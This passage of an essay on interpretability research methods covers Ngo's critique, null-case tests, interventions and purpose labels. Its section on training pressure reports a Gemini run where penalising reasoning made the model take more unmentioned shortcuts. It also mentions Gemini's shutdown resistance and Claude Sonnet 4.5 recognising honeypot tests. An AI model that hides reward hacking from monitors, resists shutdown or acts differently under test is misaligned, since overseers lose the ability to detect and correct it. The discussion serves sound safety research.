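Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chooses its projects. He argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking how a project will be useful within ten years steers people away from them. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had come up with them. Ngo sees much of AI safety research as a search for small improvements by people who have given up on understanding intelligence. He considers pragmatic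 interpretability another step in that direction, although a more principled one than his other examples.

Some people who replied did not think small improvements were a sign of giving up. One wrote that the vast majority of progress happens through small improvements. Another did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but thought such work could still greatly reduce the risk. A third pointed out that curiosity had also driven the progress in AI that created the danger. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it began to optimise for results that were easier to measure.

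The DeepMind team had already agreed that some of the field should do purely curiosity-driven work, which can lead to discoveries nobody could have planned. But it thinks there is already too much of this work, because researchers enjoy it. Its compromise is to let people follow their curiosity for a fixed period, often two weeks, and then ask them to show that their findings make some proxy task possible.

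The Sonnet 4.5 case gives Ngo some support here. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering, told the DeepMind researchers that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not very helpful along the way. His team tries features, probes and steering on a puzzling behaviour until they understand it. The DeepMind researchers think Lindsey's team is unusually good at this and doubt that most researchers should copy its approach. We also can't tell from one success how often such exploration fails, and Ngo has something much more fundamental in mind than a steering experiment.

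### When training pushes against the evidence

Experiments could test part of the dispute. A commenter who supports Gao argues that many pragmatic approaches find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards a model for hiding the behaviour. The commenter thinks that using the signal only to choose between training methods would slow this down but not prevent it. Knowledge of mechanisms might work better, because developers could correct the cause of the problem and such knowledge may be harder to evade.

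Google accidentally tested the first half of this argument. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) also reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

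Cheng (2026) quotes more details from Google's safety report in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The 61% refers to how often the reasoning contained terms related to shortcuts. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This was a small run, and Google did not use it in any released model.

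To see what these figures could mean together, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and this number also rose by 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

In this example, the problem grew by a quarter and the number of silent shortcuts quadrupled, but someone who monitored the model by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

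The commenter's worry is therefore justified for written reasoning. The diagnosis of Gemini's shutdown resistance began with the model's written reasoning, and would have been much harder if training had penalised the model for writing about disabling scripts. The DeepMind team warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could do very well on a benchmark and still miss real deception. Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

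The result does not show that knowledge of mechanisms would remain useful under the same pressure. If a developer penalised a model whenever a known circuit became active, training might produce the same behaviour through other parts of the network. A developer who understood enough of the model might notice the new mechanism, but the circuits identified so far account for only a small part of any large model.

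Something similar may have happened with the honeypots. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on very similar scenarios and suspects that this kind of training contributed to the rise in test awareness. In the steering experiment, the researchers were checking the model, not training it. If a developer trained a model until it scored 0% even with its test awareness suppressed, that score would need a new check.

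## Tests that tell the three purposes apart

How to check a result depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Joshi and colleagues therefore suggest that, before any experiment, researchers state the exact quantity their claim is about (the estimand), then the interventions it covers, and then the rival accounts that the evidence cannot rule out. They illustrate such rivals with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them, however often, will not reveal the difference, but testing them with a magnet will.

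Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give an example where this matters. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but the model had to choose one, and it chose male. Did it do so because the sentence mentions a doctor?

Lee and colleagues imagine training text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Suppose also that everyone else is a nurse and a woman. Researchers find a neuron that is active for the doctors and makes the model use masculine words. The neuron may be responding to doctors or to men.

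If the claim is that the model chooses gender by profession, the quantity to measure is

$$P(\text{masculine}\mid do(\text{doctor}),g)-P(\text{masculine}\mid do(\text{nurse}),g),$$

where $g$ is whatever the sentence says about gender, which may be nothing. The interventions are changes to the profession in English sentences about one person, so the result would not cover translation into German. One rival account is that the model uses the gender stated in the sentence and falls back on the masculine, a common default in Spanish, when there is none.

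Researchers can then test the claim in several ways, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Purpose it supports | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on held-out data | Prediction in similar cases | Labelled examples kept out of training |
| Comparison with a null case | Any of the three, by exposing results that the method would produce anyway | Repeating the whole analysis, often 20 times or more |
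| Intervention | Control | Access to the model's internals, many runs, and someone to judge the outputs |
| Prediction under changed conditions | Prediction in new settings, and explanation | New data that differ in a known way |
| A forecast that rival accounts deny | Explanation | Working out what each rival implies, and finding a case where they disagree |

### Held-out data

Suppose the researchers check 1,000 new sentences from the same source, and the neuron is active for all the male doctors and nobody else. Someone who thinks it detects doctors would have predicted its activity correctly every time, and so would someone who thinks it detects men. Checking another million sentences of the same kind would not show which of them is right.

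The neuron is still a good predictor of when the model will use masculine words in text like this. That may be all a publisher needs to estimate how many translations an editor should check.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to predict what was in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, a researcher who tests 10,000 neurons that have nothing to do with gender, at the usual threshold of $p<0.05$, should expect about 500 of them to pass by chance.

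*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes the simplest cases. For the rest, the paper recommends running the same analysis on null cases, such as copies of the network with random weights. Heap and colleagues did this for descriptions of features.

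For the translation model, the score might be how well the best neuron separates male doctors from everyone else. The researchers would randomise the weights, search for the best neuron again and record its score, and do this $B$ times. The estimated p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 random networks matches the real score, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If 3 of 100 match it, $\hat p$ is 4/101, or about 0.040. The researchers must repeat the whole search on each random network, because picking the best of many neurons can produce a high score by chance.

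The paper tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google, with linear probes that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Beating a guess was therefore weak evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment, because even random networks preserve differences between words. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in the later layers.

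The same thing happened with geography. A probe on a small Pythia model predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names with an $R^2$ of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. Only the later layers clearly beat layers with random weights. Anyone who claims that the layers build up a map should therefore report how much the layers improve the probe's predictions over those made from the names alone.

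Different null cases test different things. Shuffling the labels tests whether a method can get a good score from noise. Randomising the layers while keeping the trained representations of words, as in the geography test, shows what the trained layers add. Rotating the activations mixes the neurons together without losing information. This can test whether individual neurons are special, but it can't check a linear probe, which can fit the rotated activations just as well.

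These comparisons often take little compute. Some need only one extra run of the network, and none requires retraining the model under study. But passing them shows only that the trained model has something the null case lacks, so a neuron that learned to detect doctors and one that learned to detect men could both pass.

### Intervention

The researchers could next turn the neuron up while the model translates "The nurse hurt herself". If the translation now uses the masculine form for the nurse, and turning up other neurons by the same amount has no such effect, the researchers have found a way to control grammatical gender.

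The researchers still don't know which account is right, because both imply this result. The accounts differ over what normally activates the neuron, but the researchers set its activity themselves. Intervening on part of a model shows what that part affects, but not what it responds to.

Switching a part off can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone changes nothing, because the other still copies the input. A circuit containing only A always gives the right output, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are the same size, so a preference for the smallest circuit can't decide between them.

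Now suppose the input is 0 and somebody sets A to 1. The output becomes 1, which an account that includes only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 similarly rules out an account that includes only A, so the correct account must include both. These interventions were easy to find because the network has only two units. In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would separate the rival accounts, and even causal scrubbing can miss those interventions.

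### Changed conditions

The researchers need sentences about female doctors and male nurses to distinguish the two accounts of the translation neuron. Lee and colleagues argue that both accounts can look equally reproducible, and that researchers can tell which one justifies a fix only by testing their different predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

A model might also do both, using the stated gender when there is one and the profession when there isn't. The table shows what each account predicts.

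| English sentence | Stated gender, otherwise masculine | Profession only | Stated gender, otherwise profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor hurt himself | el doctor | el doctor | el doctor |
| The nurse hurt herself | la enfermera | la enfermera | la enfermera |
| The doctor hurt herself | la doctora | el doctor | la doctora |
| The nurse hurt himself | el enfermero | la enfermera | el enfermero |
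| The doctor lost a stethoscope | el doctor | el doctor | el doctor |
| The nurse lost a stethoscope | el enfermero | la enfermera | la enfermera |

If the neuron stays inactive when the model writes "la doctora" for the doctor who hurt herself, the neuron isn't simply a doctor detector. This result supports the stated-gender account as an explanation, because the account correctly predicted something the training text could not have shown.

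Not every change of conditions would separate the accounts. A collection of old novels might differ from the training text in almost every way, but if all its doctors are men, the accounts will agree again. Changing the task can also be informative, as in the inductive bias probe.

A failed forecast also needs careful interpretation, because a part of a model can do different things in different settings. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature that researchers found using text formatted as chat, but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. The original description may have been right about chats and wrong only about how far it applied.

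### A forecast that rivals deny

The sentences about female doctors don't settle the original question, because two of the accounts still fit. Studying the sentence about the doctor who lost a stethoscope more closely won't help, since all three accounts predict that the model will write "el doctor" there. "The nurse lost a stethoscope" does separate the two remaining accounts. If the model makes this nurse a woman, the account with a masculine default is wrong, and if it makes the nurse a man, the mixed account is wrong.

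Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, include this step in a procedure for judging whether a representation is good enough to explain the data. They look for an observation or experiment on which the hypotheses still under consideration predict different outcomes. If all the hypotheses predict much the same result, they call the test weak. If no available test can separate the hypotheses, the correct verdict is "non-determined". They have proposed a benchmark for the procedure but not yet run it, so nobody knows whether it works better than ordinary diagnostics.

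As early as 2020, Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition, especially in studies of single neurons and of maps showing which parts of an image mattered. They wanted researchers to use intuitions as a starting point for hypotheses that a test could show to be false.

Even this test can rule out only the rival explanations somebody has thought of. If the model writes "la enfermera", it may be choosing the gender by profession, or it may be using whichever Spanish form of each noun was most common in its training text, without representing gender. The researchers would have to add this second explanation to their list and look for another sentence to test it. The test may take only a few runs of the model, but thinking of the right sentence can be hard.

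### Predicting outcomes and estimating effects

Social scientists have had a similar argument about their own methods. In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman and colleagues (2021) sort studies by whether the researchers try to identify and estimate causal effects, and by how much attention they give to testing predictions of outcomes.

A company that studies its customers could forecast their behaviour, estimate what affects it, or do both. It could also do neither and just report last year's renewal rate. It could forecast who will renew without asking why, or offer discounts at random and estimate their effect without forecasting anything. The experiment might find a real effect that is so small that it barely helps predict who will renew. Hofman and colleagues want more research that does both, which they call integrative modelling. For example,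 the company might use the experiment's results to forecast renewals in a country where it has never offered discounts, then check the forecast.

The paper suggests testing models across domains or alternating between predictive and explanatory work, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary. It also recommends that researchers label each contribution by where it falls on the two questions, and register their analyses in advance when they use predictive models. Registration stops people from adjusting a forecast after seeing the result.

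Duncan Watts, who co-wrote the paper, gives a reason for these habits in his slides, *Prediction, Causation, and Interpretation in Social Science*. He argues that social scientists usually mean a causal explanation when they say "explanation", but often judge it by whether it makes sense of what already happened. A story can be plausible without giving accurate forecasts, and vice versa. If people care about causes, or about whether a result generalises, Watts thinks they should test for those directly instead of taking an understandable account as evidence of either. He still finds interpretation useful for building intuition and forming hypotheses.

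Watts also says that causal claims imply predictions. But as Salmon's penicillin example showed, these may be predictions of how often something happens, not of what happens in an individual case.

### Adequate for which purpose?

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) argues that we should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Almost every scientific model contains assumptions that scientists know to be false, so asking whether the model is true is usually a mistake. Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability, which means that people who use the model in a certain way, in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose.

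A model's adequacy therefore depends on its users, their methods and the circumstances, as well as on how closely it matches its target. A model with very accurate equations can fail as an explanation if the equations are too complicated for its users to see what matters.

One possible objection is that this approach lets any useful model pass. If a steering direction makes a model refuse, or a black box forecasts renewals, it has served its purpose, and there seems to be nothing left to criticise.

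Parker's view is stricter. She sets aside a very weak kind of adequacy, in which some way of using the model would sometimes achieve the purpose, in favour of stronger kinds. A model that is adequate for one purpose may also not be adequate for another. And a purpose can include requirements about how people achieve it, such as predicting an event "for roughly the right reasons", by taking account of the main factors that determine it. A black box that relies on bug reports could be adequate for forecasting renewals but not for forecasting them for roughly the right reasons.

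*When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), the abstract of a talk by Parker, describes how climate scientists gave some climate models less weight, or left them out, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. The scientists did not have to decide whether these were good models in general.

The worry does not go away completely, because Parker says that what counts as a successful explanation depends on one's view of explanation. Someone with low standards could still declare almost any model adequate for explaining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that even a benchmark based on usefulness can produce spurious findings if it has no null case. Joshi and colleagues similarly object that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if we can rule out accounts that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal.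 Judging by purpose therefore works best together with the tests above, which help to show whether a model meets the stated purpose.

Sometimes nobody can test adequacy directly. For example, engineers don't want to wait for a nuclear accident to learn whether their model correctly predicts how radioactive material would spread. They can test it on other materials in other places, but success on flat ground is only weak evidence that it will predict correctly for a reactor surrounded by hills. The honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were also indirect tests, and Claude's ability to recognise them was one of the important differences between the tests and the situations they were meant to represent.

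### A label that states the purpose

The people who build a representation often don't know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from microbe research to argue that this can make adequacy for purpose a poor standard for judging data models. If the makers don't know the purpose, they can't check the data against it. One partial remedy is to report which purposes a representation has served well so far, so that the next user can tell whether a new purpose needs new tests.

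Ordinary wording is not precise enough to tell the three purposes apart. Joshi and colleagues relied mainly on a language model to estimate the share of published claims that went further than the evidence. When they gave the same claims and instructions to seven models, the estimates ranged from 34% to 66%, and much of the disagreement was about how strong a claim the wording made.

Joshi and colleagues instead offer a checklist on which authors state what they measured, which rung of Pearl's causal ladder their method reaches and which rung their claim requires. Authors also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test the result, and where the result stops applying.

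Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, also consider the people who will use the explanation. They want engineers to write down who needs to understand what, why, in how much depth and with what help, and when to revise these requirements. If the system is too complicated for those people to understand, engineers can build a simpler explanatory model alongside it, with its scope, assumptions and evidence stated.

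They also ask for different evidence depending on what the simpler model is meant to explain. If it is meant to explain the system's behaviour, engineers should compare its predictions with the system's, decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, and say where the simpler model is unreliable. If it is meant to explain the world, agreement with the system is not enough, and they need independent evidence about the world. Zhu and colleagues warn that people may mistake an accessible account for a causal mechanism. A SHAP plot for the renewal model could meet the first standard without meeting the second.

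A label for the translation neuron could combine these ideas if the neuron passed the comparison with random networks and the intervention test, and if the results with changed sentences fitted the mixed account.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Explain how the model chooses grammatical gender |
| Intended users | Engineers checking translations for bias |
| Target | This trained model, not doctors and nurses in the world |
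| Claim | The neuron makes masculine words more likely. It follows the stated gender, or the profession if no gender is stated |
| Evidence | New sentences, 20 random networks, changes to the neuron, and sentences with female doctors and male nurses |
| Range | English to Spanish, one person per sentence, two professions |
| Not ruled out | The model may use the most common Spanish form of each noun |
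| Not tested for | Correcting bias by switching the neuron off |
| Review | After any further training |

The last two entries are easy to leave out. An engineer who reads that the neuron makes masculine words more likely may want to switch it off to remove the bias, but that could also make the model refer to men as women in sentences that state their gender. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) similarly treats the task and any planned interventions as part of a model's design. It accepts a black box as a fast substitute for a slower simulation, as long as physicists establish the range where the black box is valid.

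There is little evidence yet on whether such labels change what readers conclude. Zhu and colleagues illustrated their approach with two hypothetical cases and did not test it on people. The closest evidence is Tešić and Hahn's test of a warning about correlations, but their participants saw the warning together with the explanations. An engineer who receives only the neuron's name in someone else's summary would not see the label.
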